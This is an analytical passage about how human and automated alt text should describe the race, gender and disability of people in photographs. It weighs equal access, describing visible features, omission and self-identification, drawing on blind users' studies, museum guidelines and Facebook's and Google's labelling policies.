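A better reply is to adjust the order and length of the description. Cooper Hewitt gives its images a short and a long description. For one photograph, the short description is "A man plays a tenor saxophone", and the long one adds his medium-dark skin, pinstripe suit and pink tie. For a playground picture, only the long description mentions that two of the children are in wheelchairs. This keeps the emphasis on the action, but anyone who hears only the short description learns less than a sighted viewer would at a glance. Blue, another of Bennett and colleagues'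 participants, wanted to choose the contexts in which appearance is described. That would let readers decide how much emphasis is too much, though the emphasis would still be unfair if describers mentioned race for only some people.

It is harder to keep blind readers from taking a sighted person's guess as fact. A sighted viewer who takes the conference speaker for a woman can look again, but a blind reader who hears "woman" may have nothing to check it against. Bennett and colleagues note that screen reader users in earlier research trusted AI descriptions more than they should have, although many people say they don't trust them. Sincere, one of their participants, pointed out that a description is a blind person's first visual impression of a photo. If it turns out to be wrong, she has to process the correction and compare the two versions in her mind.

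Supporters of equal access can reply that the describer should present the guess as a guess and give the visible details behind it. They can also point out that omitting the trait does not stop blind people from guessing. These are good replies when a person writes the description, but doubt is hard to convey on a large scale. Hanley and colleagues recount that Facebook tried attaching a measure of confidence to each item in its automatic descriptions. Users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so the company instead began every description with "Image may contain", which warns users that something may be wrong but does not show which items are doubtful.

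Stating the guess as a guess also does little for the person photographed. Hanley and colleagues contrast private inferences with labels that a platform publishes. A sighted viewer's mistake about someone's gender can go unspoken, whereas a label in a public caption can reach that person and everyone they know. Giving the reader equal access can therefore expose the person in the picture more. The equal-access argument is stronger for an app that answers privately than for public alt text, because a private answer is closer to a sighted viewer's glance.

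Sighted viewers also differ in what they see. Four of the 17 people of colour in Bennett and colleagues' study could pass as white, so a stranger might describe them differently from someone who knows their background. Wiles, another participant, tries to look visibly queer and despairs when people see "someone who you're not". Even descriptions that seem plain depend on what the viewer is used to. Hanley and colleagues suggest that people in a very homogeneous society might not need concepts for differences in skin tone or eye shape.

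Cooper Hewitt acknowledges that descriptions are "inherently subjective" and that there is seldom a single right answer. Its staff discuss difficult images in group meetings and ask one another what they are assuming. This can reveal assumptions that one person would miss, though a group of similar people may all miss the same ones, and a social network has too many pictures to discuss each one. Disagreement between viewers doesn't defeat the equal-access view, because there are some details they would rarely disagree about. Nearly everyone who looked at the conference photograph would see the speaker's cane and dark skin. If viewers would disagree about the speaker's gender, a describer who wants to give blind readers equal access should tell them so.

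## The case for describing visible features instead of identities

Describers who are unsure of someone's race, gender or disability can still report the visible features behind their guess. They can describe skin tone and hair instead of race, clothing and hairstyle instead of gender, and canes, wheelchairs and guide dogs instead of disability. Blind interviewees, museums and universities come closer to agreeing on this rule than on any other. But it works much better for some traits than for others, and part of its appeal comes from the doubtful idea that visible features are neutral facts.

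### What people want from a describer who cannot ask

In Bennett and colleagues' study, 24 of the 25 participants preferred that strangers describe them with concrete details rather than labels. They wanted describers who knew them, or could contact them, to use the participants' own words. Twenty-four thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they kept to appearance.

The advice about which features to mention comes from Taylor and Aqua, two participants who run Facebook groups where people help each other describe images. They suggested approximating skin tone and describing hairstyles instead of assuming a race, and describing clothes, accessories and hair instead of assuming a gender. For disability, they suggested naming the access technology.

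Such wide agreement is striking because the same participants split three ways over whether companies should release AI descriptions of race, gender and disability at all. But the first question put participants in the position of the person photographed, and the second was about respect for that person, so their answers do not show how well a listener can picture a stranger from details such as skin tone and clothing.

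Bennett and colleagues' photograph of the masked person with a cane shows what the listener gains and loses when "a person with darker skin" replaces the labels "Black", "disabled" and "non-binary". The rest of the description stays the same: one hand in a pocket and the other on the cane, a short mohawk, a jacket, shorts, tennis shoes and glasses. The listener can still infer a disability from the cane. "Darker" doesn't specify darker than what, though most listeners will probably understand what is meant. The listener can no longer tell that the person is non-binary, because describers also use "they" for anyone whose gender they don't know.

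### The museums' wording rules

Museum staff often cannot ask the person in a picture how they identify, since that person may be long dead or imaginary. Hanley and colleagues compared the written rules for describing images at Cooper Hewitt and the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago (MCA). The rules are similar, partly because Bahram advised both museums.

| Trait | Cooper Hewitt | MCA |
|---|---|---|
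| Skin tone | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible; recommends the five emoji terms, from "light" to "dark" | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible and important to the content |
| Race and ethnicity | "Black" or "white" where skin tone is obvious; "Asian", "African" or "Latinx" only if the describer has verified it | "Black", "Latino" or "Asian" if obvious and known |
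| Gender | "Person" and "they" if unknown; otherwise gender if "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | "Person" by default; gender if it matters to the content and is "clearly evident and verifiable" |
| Disability | Include physical disabilities; the example names wheelchairs | No rule |

Small differences in the wording of guidelines can change a description. The MCA requires gender to be both evident and verifiable, so its staff would have to call the conference speaker a "person" until they had verified the speaker's gender. Cooper Hewitt uses "and/or", so its staff could write "woman" without checking if the suit and earrings looked like a clear enough performance of gender. They could also write "Black" based on the speaker's skin, while the MCA's staff would have to know the speaker's race. The MCA described its rules on race as still in development.

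Cooper Hewitt treats "black" and "white" as more specific words for skin tone, but most listeners will hear them as races. A describer who follows this guidance may therefore state an identity while believing they have only described a colour.

The museum recommends the emoji terms because people already use them widely. Accessible Social's *Emoji*, a guide for people who post on social media, lists the built-in description of a raised hand in the second-darkest shade as "Raised Hand: Medium-Dark Skin Tone". Screen reader users may therefore have heard the terms often in messages, but they may not know what the shades look like.

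Cooper Hewitt's examples show how the museum applies the gender rule. In a 1967 drawing of a concept car, the driver is a "man" and the person leaning on the windshield in a red bikini is a "woman" because, the museum explains, gender is clearly performed in the picture and important to its content. In a photograph of two visitors playing with levers in an exhibition, both are "people" because the museum does not know how they identify. The long description mentions one visitor's halter top and bare shoulder and the other's long hair, so many listeners will picture two women anyway. The museum concedes in its guidelines that such features tend to indicate masculinity or femininity "inadvertently".

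Several other institutions give similar advice. The Carter, a museum, wrote its style guide with Lighthouse for the Blind of Fort Worth. In the American Alliance of Museums' *Behind the Image* (2025), the Carter's staff recommend naming race or gender only if the describer knows or has clearly verified it. Otherwise they describe observable characteristics, including skin tone. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* recommends calling strangers "person" or "individual" and describing their hair, clothing or expression if these matter in context. The Carnegie Museum of Art's *Image Descriptions* prefers "person" or "figure" to gendered words unless the work's title gives a gender.

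The American Anthropological Association illustrates this approach with a photograph of someone called Nell. If the describer doesn't know Nell, the association suggests writing "a light-skinned person with short black hair" and changing "she" to "they". But it keeps the name, and many listeners will assume from the name alone that Nell is a woman.

This agreement is only partial. Getty's *alt text*, a guide from the Los Angeles arts institution, advises writers to leave out both race and skin tone unless the surrounding text gives a compelling reason to include them, so Getty evidently doesn't regard skin tone as a safe substitute for race.

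All these rules also assume that the writer can tell observation from inference, which AI models often fail to do. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models drift from visible evidence to unsupported interpretation once a disability comes up, sometimes presenting the disability as a deficit. Targeted prompts and further training reduced the drift substantially. A company that wants its model to describe a wheelchair without speculating about the person in it therefore has to prompt or train the model to do so, and test the results.

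### Describing people who do not exist

An invented character can't tell anyone how they identify. In *That's in the eye of the beholder*, Edwards, Polster and colleagues (2021) worked with 25 disabled people on descriptions of nine fictional disabled characters. An artist had drawn the characters for Google, whose designers wanted pictures of users for software mock-ups. Google had tried photographs of consenting employees, but worried about using their likenesses in settings the employees could not control.

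Edwards's (2023) dissertation, *The Who and How of Image Accessibility in Practice*, describes the study in more detail. Before each session, participants sketched themselves from the shoulders up or described themselves in a sentence. The researchers then showed them four to six of the characters, favouring those whose disabilities were closest to the participants' own, with a draft description of each. Participants discussed each description's detail, length, accuracy and wording, and whether it represented the character fairly. The researchers held nine focus groups and three interviews of this kind, followed by individual interviews with 16 of the participants, and revised the descriptions along the way.

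Several of the example descriptions in the dissertation mostly report what a viewer can see. One implies a character's disability by describing assistive aids, and another illustrates accurate wording for a service dog. Edwards identifies two descriptions as early versions. One assumed a character's age, and the other hedged about the gender of a couple holding a baby. This suggests that the wording moved away from both assumptions and hedges. Edwards also gives an example with too much detail about a wheelchair user's groceries, which shows that a visible detail is not always worth including.

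One character has vitiligo, a condition that leaves pale patches on the skin, and Edwards shows a description of it written for an inclusive or educational setting. A describer who sees pale patches and writes "vitiligo" has made a diagnosis, even though the visible feature and the medical name are almost the same here.

The study is better evidence about wording than about what blind readers want to hear. The dissertation's table of participants lists 11 of the 25 as blind or having low vision, and nine of these used a screen reader at least sometimes. Most of the others could presumably compare the description with the picture, which helps in spotting inaccuracies, but they did not have to rely on the description. Two of the six authors had led the Google project that produced the pictures.

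The lessons also don't fully apply to photographs. An artist can decide whether a character is Black or disabled, but a stranger in a photograph has an identity that the photographer did not invent and may not know. Edwards and colleagues stress that writing and reading a description both involve layers of interpretation. The artist decides how to draw a disabled person, the describer decides what the drawing shows, and the reader forms an idea of the character from the description. A describer who keeps to visible features still has to decide what the drawing shows.

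### Leaving the conclusion to the reader

Hanley and colleagues suggest that people with such different interests favour describing visible features because it respects the autonomy of both the person photographed and the blind reader. The person photographed remains free to define their own identity or to use no label. The blind reader gets evidence from which to infer race or gender and, like a sighted viewer, can choose not to infer anything.

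If the describer of the conference photograph mentions dark brown skin, cropped grey hair and a white cane, the blind student can conclude that the speaker is probably Black and has a visual impairment. The student may also wrongly conclude that the speaker is a woman, but the description doesn't say so, and a speaker who reads it on the conference page will find nothing untrue about themselves.

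The argument is weaker for the reader, who can draw conclusions only from the details someone else chose to give her. Hanley and colleagues point out that an automated system is likely to offer fairly crude cues, such as clothing, hairstyle and jewellery. An assistant that answers follow-up questions can supply more details, if it describes them accurately and the reader knows what to ask.

Assistive devices are the easiest case. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair, which software can recognise reliably, which people broadly agree on how to define, and which is visible. It is much harder to agree on who counts as "woman" or "Asian", or to tell by looking. Even so, mentioning the wheelchair may draw irrelevant attention to a disability, or to one that the viewer has wrongly inferred. Describers who mention only what is visible don't have to judge identity, but they still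 have to decide whether the feature matters.

### The trouble with skin-tone words

Some participants of colour in Bennett and colleagues' study worried that calling people "light" or "dark" feeds colourism, which is prejudice against darker skin, including among people of the same race. A describer can reduce this risk by naming a colour, such as "brown skin", instead of a position on a scale, and by describing pale skin as readily as dark skin. But any accurate description of skin conveys roughly how light or dark it is, so careful wording can make the comparison less prominent but can't remove it. Wording also can't correct the photograph, and Bennett and colleagues note that cameras capture lighter skin tones differently from darker ones.

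Hoang, one of the participants, considered skin tone useful but had never come across a description of it that he liked. He found "medium skin tone" ambiguous: "If you don't have color perception, what does that mean?" Even listeners who remember colours may learn little from such terms. Cooper Hewitt's examples use "medium-dark" for Michelle Obama, the boxer Mike Tyson and a saxophonist, and also for the caricatures of a Moor and a Turk on a Spanish Civil War poster. Obama's portrait shows her skin in shades of grey. The term is defensible in each case, but a listener could not tell from it alone which of these people is African American.

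Finer distinctions don't necessarily help. Some participants had made a Memoji, Apple's customisable cartoon face, and Kai found she could adjust the skin's undertones by percentage. She thought she might have cool undertones but had no idea how cool. But Marvelette was pleased with the range of terms for skin, hair and eyes. She tells blind people that she is Latina and has "caramel, Brown skin", because she has met white blind people who don't realise how many shades of brown there are. Her description works partly because it includes the word "Latina", which a stranger describing her wouldn't know to use.

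Describing hair texture or facial features as well as skin tone would give the listener more information. Hoang feared that short descriptions would lose the variety of people's appearance, but participants had no suggestions for enriching the description of a stranger. For someone who has never seen colour, "dark brown skin" is mainly a clue to race. It is sometimes a poor clue because, as Marvelette said, skin tone and racial identity don't always match. Changing the adjective can't solve this, so when race is the point of the picture, as on the page about the panel on race and disability, the describer should try to find out how the speaker identifies.

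### Too few cues, and the wrong ones

Listeners may read too much into a detail when they have few others. Hanley and colleagues imagine a description that says only "person" and "red nail polish". The nail polish may persuade the listener that the person is a woman, and may also reinforce the belief that only women wear it. Adding a detail can also change what another suggests, as "long hair" may suggest one gender by itself and another alongside "guitar". These examples are hypothetical, and Hanley and colleagues call for research into what blind users infer from such details.

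The conference speaker presents the same difficulty. A describer who mentions only the navy suit and cropped hair may lead listeners to picture a man, while one who mentions only the gold earrings may lead them to picture a woman, though both descriptions would be true. Mentioning all three gives a fairer impression and takes only a few more words. The describer could add that the speaker's gender isn't clear from the picture, to warn listeners against relying on any one cue. Better wording can therefore meet much of this objection, if the description has room for several details and the describer doesn't pick only those that support their own guess.

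Hanley and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that the choice of features already reflects social categories. Describers mention skin tone because people use it to sort one another by race, and they seldom mention features that have no such use. A describer who writes "dark brown skin" and leaves out "Black" has still picked skin tone because of its connection with race. Describers can't avoid this by rewording, because a description without any socially meaningful features would be of little use.

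This objection is a stronger argument against calling visible features neutral than against mentioning them. "Dark brown skin" can be true of someone who doesn't identify as Black, and "holding a white cane" is true whether or not the person holding it can read large print. Society has taught describers which features to notice, but those who keep to such phrases still make fewer claims that the person photographed could dispute.

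### When "person" is not enough

A few of the non-binary and transgender people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted describers to assume their gender correctly, as a form of affirmation. For example, a transgender woman may have chosen her clothes, hair and make-up so that people will see her as a woman. The description "a person in a green dress" may be accurate, but it doesn't give her the recognition she wanted from the photograph.

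Cooper Hewitt's rule about clearly performed gender would allow "woman" here. But describers will find gender clearest in people who look the way they expect men and women to look. If they call these people "men" and "women" and everyone else a "person", listeners may start to hear "person" as a hint that someone looks unusual. Describers can avoid this by calling everyone a "person", but then they acknowledge nobody's gender.

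Describing visible features is even less helpful to a non-binary speaker who wants recognition, because no hairstyle or piece of clothing reliably shows that someone is non-binary. A describer could list every visible detail of the conference photograph and still give listeners no reason to think of the word the speaker uses for their gender. The describer would have to learn that word from the speaker to include it.

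## The case for leaving these traits out

Some people would leave race, gender and disability out of a description unless the describer knows how the person identifies. For the conference photograph, they would accept the short version, "A person in a navy suit speaks at a lectern", because it makes no claim about the speaker's identity that could be wrong. The case for leaving these traits out is strongest when software writes the description, because software can't ask people how they identify and describes far more of them than a museum's staff does.

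### Why a wrong label can be worse than none

Blind readers usually can't check a description, so a mistake may go unnoticed until it causes trouble. In *Accessibility Research*, an account of their work on automatic alt text at Facebook, Schiller and Farivar (2017) give the example of software that mislabels a small woman as a child. A blind user who knows that their friend has no children may then make an awkward comment. Schiller and Farivar concluded from interviews with blind users that giving wrong information about a picture can often be worse than leaving out uncertain items.

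Software also makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram photos. According to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*, the software misgendered trans men around 30% of the time and non-binary people every time. Software that can only label people "man" or "woman" can't label a non-binary person correctly, however well it is trained.

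High overall accuracy can hide how often software mislabels non-binary people. Suppose a company lets its software use the word "woman" only if the word is right at least 98% of the time. If the software applies the word to 10,000 people, it can mislabel 200 of them and still pass. If 100 of the 10,000 are non-binary, it mislabels all 100, so half the mistakes fall on 1% of the people. A stricter test would reduce the mistakes, but the software would still have no word for non-binary people.

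A platform that runs the same model on every photo may misgender a person each time they upload a picture, while someone who writes alt text for one photograph can make that mistake only once. Bennett and colleagues point out that such errors could ruin whole photo libraries for some non-binary and transgender participants. Popular Science's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Translate Facebook Photos For The Blind* noted that even a 1% error rate could mean millions of mistakes, since people were sharing two billion images a day on Facebook and its sister services in 2016.

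That figure overstates the harm, since many of these pictures never reach a screen reader user. But sighted people sometimes see the descriptions too. Hanley and colleagues recount that when Facebook's pictures failed to load during an outage on 3 July 2019, the automatic descriptions appeared in their place. If the descriptions had included gender, many people would have found out that day which gender Facebook's software had assigned them.

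### How Facebook chose what to leave out

Before automatic alt text, screen reader users who came to a photo on Facebook heard only the name of the person who shared it and the word "photo" (Facebook, 2016). Wu, Wieland and colleagues (2017) explain in *Automatic Alt-text* how the company built the tool, and Hanley and colleagues draw on that paper to describe how the company chose the words.

Facebook had 30 people pick out three to ten prominent "concepts" in each of a number of photos from a random set of 200,000. It took the 200 most common concepts as candidates, then removed 103, leaving 97.

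| Concepts | Decision | Facebook's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Woman", "man", "girl", "boy" | Removed | Gender is more complex, personal and dependent on culture than a photo can show |
| "Young", "happy" | Removed | The meaning is fuzzy and depends on context |
| "Landmark" | Removed | An algorithm has trouble learning it |
| "Baby", "child", "smiling", "eyeglasses", "beard", "jewelry" | Kept | Prominent in photos, specific in meaning and easy enough for software to recognise |

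The annotators had picked gender words often enough to make them candidates for the list, so Facebook was removing something that sighted people notice. It fairly consistently kept what is visible, such as a smile, and left out what has to be inferred, such as happiness. But it also kept "beard" and "jewelry", which can both suggest a gender, and Hanley and colleagues could not tell whether Facebook intended this.

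The software also had to recognise each concept accurately. In a post about the launch, Facebook gives a minimum precision of 0.8, meaning that a word had to be right at least 80% of the times the software used it, and the minimum for some concepts was as high as 0.99. Hanley and colleagues describe a threshold for the software's confidence in its answer, about 80% for most concepts and 98% for a few sensitive ones. A Facebook representative told a reporter that anything involving race would need much more confidence than usual, but the research paper doesn't mention race.

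High thresholds reduce mistakes but leave more pictures undescribed. Facebook could find at least one concept in just over half of its photos, so a blind user might hear nothing useful about many of the others.

Facebook could have included more doubtful items if it had kept the confidence ratings that users found cumbersome. Schiller and Farivar report that the ratings also made the system seem "ominous or robotic" and made participants believe it less. That may have been healthy, since blind users tend to trust AI descriptions too much. But without the ratings, Facebook could only include a doubtful word or leave it out, because "Image may contain" applies equally to every item in the list.

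A description gave the number of people, whether they were smiling, the objects and then the setting. For the conference photograph, the tool might have produced "Image may contain: one person, jewelry, indoor." Blocking the word "woman" would have kept Facebook from misgendering the speaker, but the word "jewelry," for the speaker's earrings, could still lead listeners to picture a woman.

Even these bare lists helped. *Automatic Alt-text* reports a two-week trial in which Facebook randomly assigned 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, to browse with or without the descriptions. In the accompanying survey, 73% of those without the descriptions said it was extremely hard to tell what recent photos were about, compared with 42% of those who had them. So a tool can leave out gender and still be useful. But 42% is a large share, and when asked how to improve the tool, 26% wanted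 more detail about the people in the pictures.

Facebook (2021) later expanded the tool to more than 1,200 concepts, using a model trained on billions of public Instagram images and their hashtags. It changed the opening words to "May be" and added a panel where users could ask for more detail, such as the position of each person or object. The company checked how well the concepts worked across gender, skin tone and age, and left out any it could not identify reliably. A company can run such checks, for example on whether its software recognises weddings equally well across skin tones, without ever mentioning skin tone in the descriptions. Hanley and colleagues found no announcement that Facebook had changed its policy on gender or race words.

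Facebook's tool seems to have stayed simple. EZUD's *AI Image Description for Social Media*, an undated guide, describes the tool's output as tags such as "May contain: 2 people, smiling, outdoor, tree", without any description of what the people are doing. The guide is weak evidence about the current version, because the wording of these tags matches neither Facebook's 2016 announcement nor its 2021 one.

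### What Google and other companies decided

In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision, a service that developers use to label images, stopped returning "man" and "woman" and began labelling everyone a "person", according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). In VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a Google spokesperson said that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the change followed the company's principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

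If Google is right that a picture can't show a person's gender, better software would make no difference. Amazon's equivalent service, Rekognition, was still predicting "male" or "female" in April 2021. According to Hanley and colleagues, Amazon described this as a prediction from the physical appearance of a face in a particular image. The two companies could have agreed about every test result and still disagreed about the label, because Google treated "woman" as a claim about who someone is and Amazon treated it as a claim about how a face looks. Supporters of equal access want to know how a face looks to others, but a listener who hears only "woman" can't tell which meaning is intended.

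Microsoft's captioning service seemed to include gender only sometimes. A blind person using two apps built on different companies' services could hear "woman" from one and "person" from the other for the same photo.

Hanley and colleagues distinguish three doubts: whether the software is accurate, whether categories such as race and gender are fixed and visible at all, and whether a trait matters in a given picture. They warn companies not to assume that settling one doubt settles the others. Facebook's 98% threshold addresses only accuracy, and Google's objection concerns what a picture can show, so neither helps a describer decide whether the speaker's race belongs in a caption about a sound system.

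Companies have also removed words to stop a scandal from happening again. In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas". More than two years later, Wired magazine found that Google had responded by blocking searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Wu and colleagues cited the incident as a reason for Facebook's strict thresholds. In 2021, Facebook apologised after its recommendation software labelled Black men in a video as "primates", according to Biometric Update's *Facebook disables feature after algorithm racism incident*.

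These incidents justify caution about software that labels people, but they give little reason to leave out race words in particular. The insulting words were names of animals, which a list of banned identity terms would not have caught. Banning words is also harder with VLMs, which write their own sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list, so their developers have to rely more on training and instructions.

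### Blind people who wanted companies to wait

It wasn't only companies that favoured holding back. The nine participants in Bennett and colleagues' study who opposed releasing AI descriptions of race, gender and disability for now gave four main reasons:

- **Discrimination.** The people whom AI would misdescribe already face discrimination, and these participants did not want software to add to it. Tracey called being misgendered by AI "one more microaggression" from technology that is supposed to help.
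- **Prejudice among blind people.** A biased description could teach blind listeners to be biased. If it is their only source of information about a picture, they may have no way of checking it and no reason to try. Yvonne was seeing many anti-Black messages on Facebook at the time and thought that biased descriptions would compound their effect.
- **Lower standards.** Releasing a feature despite documented harm would imply that technology for disabled people doesn't need to meet the usual ethical standards. Yvonne objected to the attitude "it is biased, let's just give it to people anyway".
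- **The work of unlearning.** Correcting a false first impression, the burden that Sincere described, could waste time and further harm listeners' understanding of race, gender and disability.

Yvonne's point about standards is a reply to Parker's view that something is better than nothing. Parker compares a flawed description with having none, while Yvonne compares it with what a company would dare to release to everyone else. Her objection might no longer apply if companies tested such features properly and published the results. Another participant, Rico, wanted to know that a diverse group was working on them.

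Better testing would not remove the doubts of the ten more sceptical participants. Taylor said that two people who look the same might differ in gender, race and disability, and that AI would have no way to detect this. Others pointed to the harm AI had already done to people like them. Hoang feared that companies would collect information about people's appearance and share it in ways users could not see.

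Taylor's argument counts against any identity label derived from a photograph alone, including one written by a sighted describer, but not against a description such as "dark brown skin". Hoang's fear is also a problem for supporters of omission, because leaving the word out protects the person photographed from a public label but doesn't stop a company from analysing their face and storing the result.

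Bennett and colleagues advise against releasing AI descriptions of people's appearance while the risks remain poorly understood. They would rather have software help people write descriptions, for example by prompting them to think about what they actually know about the person in the image. This would reduce careless guesses, but it wouldn't help with the many photos that nobody describes. Facebook considered asking people to check the automatic descriptions of photos they had uploaded, but worried about the amount of work and about making blind users feel indebted to their friends.

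### What omission costs the listener

In 2017, the artist and researcher Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through Facebook's image description tool for an exhibition called "Image May Contain". One showed President Kennedy in a car in Dallas moments before his assassination. The tool described it as "Ten people, car", as Hanley and colleagues recount.

Adding race and gender would have done little to fix this description, because the listener needs Kennedy's name and the date. The example is therefore a better argument against short lists of tags than against leaving out these traits. A fairer test would be a photograph of Black students sitting at a whites-only lunch counter. A rule that always omits race would apply even here, and a description such as "Four people, counter" would not tell the listener that the students are protesting segregation.

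Chancey Fleet, an accessibility scholar and advocate, called Facebook's tool "famously useless in the blind community" despite its glowing reviews in the mainstream press. Her criticism is compatible with the results of Facebook's trial, which compared the tool with no description at all. Blind people can find a photo easier to understand with the tool than without it and still think it tells them very little. Bennett and colleagues' participants disagreed about its value. Hoang used the tags to decide whether a post was worth a closer look, whereas Taylor called them "such a teaser", with just enough information to show what was missing.

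Fleet and Taylor complained that the tool said too little in general, and a longer description could still leave out race and gender. The charge of paternalism is a more direct objection to leaving these traits out. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and some of Facebook's reasons fit this definition. It worried, for example, that a wrong tag could lead blind users to make "inappropriate comments" about other people's photos. Blind adults can decide for themselves whether to take that risk, as sighted adults do whenever they comment on a picture they may have misread. Many of the tool's users had asked for more detail about people.

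The charge of paternalism is much weaker if the purpose is to protect the person photographed, who has not agreed to let software guess their gender. It is not paternalistic to stop one person from putting another at risk. Facebook gave reasons of this kind too, including the danger of offensive tags. Hanley and colleagues also direct the charge at companies that remove every visual clue to gender, not at those that only block the words. Facebook's descriptions did mention beards and jewellery, but these told listeners very little about gender.

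The screen reader users Facebook consulted for the 2021 version said that accuracy was paramount, which gave the company another argument for leaving these traits out. That is a good reason not to state a guess as a fact, but it doesn't show that these users would object to hearing a person's apparent gender if they had asked for it and the software presented it as a guess. Facebook could have put such a guess in the panel it already had for giving more detail on request.

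Silent omission is especially confusing when software can leave a detail out for several reasons, because listeners can't tell which one applies. If the description of a man doesn't mention a beard, he may be clean-shaven, or the software's confidence may have been just below the threshold for mentioning one. If it doesn't mention that he is a man, the software may have recognised this easily but been set not to report it.

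Users also could not easily look up the rule, because Facebook does not publish its policies on describing people. Hanley and colleagues went through 539 search results, most of them duplicates, to piece the policies together. Press coverage was misleading too. Popular Science reported that the algorithm needed to be much more certain about gender than about pizza, although Facebook had removed words such as "man" and "woman" from the list.

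Companies could fix much of this with a single notice in the settings stating that the tool never mentions gender. The notice would not make photo descriptions any longer to listen to. It would not tell the blind student anything more about the conference speaker, but she would know that the tool described the speaker as "one person" because of a policy.

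## The case for letting the photographed person decide

The conference organisers can also ask their opening speaker what the description should say. People who would let the speaker decide think each person is the only reliable source for their own identity. This speaker would probably supply "Black", "non-binary" and "low-vision", or might ask for no label.

All 25 screen reader users in the study by Bennett and colleagues wanted describers to refer to them in the language they use for themselves. Twenty-four also thought that AI descriptions would be ethical only if people could control how the software describes them and could opt in to or out of having it analyse their pictures. A company that scanned everyone's face and then let people edit the descriptions would give them control over the wording but no choice about the analysis.

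### What only the person knows

A describer who guesses the right category may still choose a word the person would not use. Some disabled people prefer "disabled person" because they see disability as inseparable from who they are, while others prefer "person with a disability" to assert their humanity first. Taylor, one of Bennett and colleagues' participants, is proud to be blind and autistic but would accept a cure for their chronic illnesses "in a second", so they talk about each condition differently. Several participants also changed their words to suit the audience. They might say "brown" or "Black" in their own communities and "person of color" in mostly white, professional company.

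Asking doesn't always produce a settled answer. Danielle is a transgender woman but is still exploring her gender and doesn't know whether that is where she will "land". Creo has not yet traced their Native American heritage and is reluctant to claim it. A provisional answer from either is still better founded than a stranger's guess, as long as they can change it later.

Supporters of equal access can object that people are authorities on their own identity but not on how they look to others, which some blind readers want to know. Suppose the speaker asks the organisers to write only "a person at a lectern". Sighted visitors to the conference page will still see the speaker's dark brown skin and white cane. The speaker has a strong claim to decide which identity words appear, but a weaker claim to keep from blind visitors the visible details they have agreed to show everyone else. Sophie's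 worry about emphasis is a reason to move the cane to a longer description, but not to leave it out altogether.

### Asking before publishing

Asking works best when the describer is already in contact with the person. Sasqya, another participant, wants the organisers of public events to mention what type of cane she was using, the colour of her dress and skin, and her type of hair. They can ask her because they have her contact details and time before they publish, and she is happy to answer. A short question on the form speakers already fill in would be enough.

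Few other describers are in this position. Hanley and colleagues point out that a describer may be able to contact whoever is in the picture, but they also compare the 2,500 works in the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago's collection with the 350 million images Facebook users upload each day. A platform can't hold back that many pictures while it waits for replies. Nor can the uploader always answer for the people shown, since a single wedding photograph may include 40 guests.

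Describers cannot ask a passer-by in a news photograph, or the people in a street scene from 1900, how they identify. Letters or a biography may record how a historical figure identified, though some of the terms may now sound offensive, and most people in archive photographs left no such record. So describers need another rule for people they cannot reach, such as keeping to visible details.

### Reading a profile

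Participants thought a describer could use the gender on someone's social media profile instead of asking. They also suggested that platforms could offer an opt-in feature that inserts profile details, such as pronouns, into descriptions of a user's pictures.

For this to work, the user must have filled in the field, and the software must identify which person in the picture the profile belongs to. That is simple for a portrait used as a profile picture and much harder for a group photograph. Pronouns also convey only part of what readers want to know, since someone who uses "she" may be a woman or non-binary, and the pronoun doesn't indicate race or disability. Bennett and colleagues mention advice to add pronouns to one's surname in video-conferencing software, a workaround for platforms that had no proper place for them.

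A profile is easier to keep up to date than alt text. If a transgender man changes the gender on his profile, software that uses that field can update the descriptions of all his photographs, whereas a friend's old alt text will still describe him as a woman until someone edits it. Bennett and colleagues recommend making sure people know they can update their preferences. The software must also give the profile priority over its own interpretation of the picture, because a VLM may otherwise override the person's stated identity.

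### Writing one's own description

If people write the alt text for their own pictures, no one has to ask them or look them up. In *Accessibility of Profile Pictures*, Mott, Tang and Cutrell (2023) studied how screen reader users respond to such descriptions and how sighted people would write them. At the time, only a few platforms let users add alt text to a profile picture, and on sites such as LinkedIn a screen reader announced only the person's name.

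The researchers interviewed 16 American screen reader users, 14 of whom had lost their sight at birth or in childhood. Participants explored a website of fictional profiles while imagining they were hiring someone for a customer service job, looking for professional contacts or getting to know members of a video game forum. In each scenario they read the same profiles with four styles of description.

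| Style | What the listener heard |
|---|---|
| Default | The person's name |
| Brief | Gender, hair colour and eye colour |
| Descriptive | Gender, race, hair, eyes, clothing, pose and, where appropriate, background |
| Narrated | The same details in the first person, after "I'm" and the name, read by a voice actor of the same gender and race as the fictional person |

Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred the descriptive and narrated styles. One wanted to know whether a company employed people from the communities she belonged to. Another hoped to spot a shared interest, such as a sports team, that could start a conversation. Everyone heard the styles in the same order, from least to most detailed, so the brief version may have seemed poor partly because a fuller one followed. But participants had concrete uses for the extra details, so the order is unlikely to explain the whole preference.

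The narrated style also changed who participants thought had written the description. One said she didn't necessarily know who had written a text description, and that it was nice to hear people "take ownership" of theirs. Another thought this mattered especially for race and disability, since someone might prefer "Indian" to "Asian", or want neither. But the researchers had written every description, and actors had read the narrated ones. The study therefore shows that listeners value signs of authorship, but not that they could tell a real self-description from an imitation. Mott and colleagues suggest that people could write their alt text in the first person, which gives some of the same reassurance without a recording. Recordings are slow for many screen reader users, who set their software to speak much faster than people normally talk.

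The researchers then asked seven sighted employees of a large technology company to write alt text for their own profile pictures. Four mentioned their gender, three their race or ethnicity, and one the background. One woman's first attempt was "young, and lively, looking to go above and beyond", which described her attitude to work and nothing in the picture. After hearing the four styles, she rewrote it to say that she was an Asian Indian woman in her mid-20s with black hair, smiling and leaning near a white wall. All six participants whose pictures showed a person now included gender and race or ethnicity. (The seventh used a picture of a bovine.)

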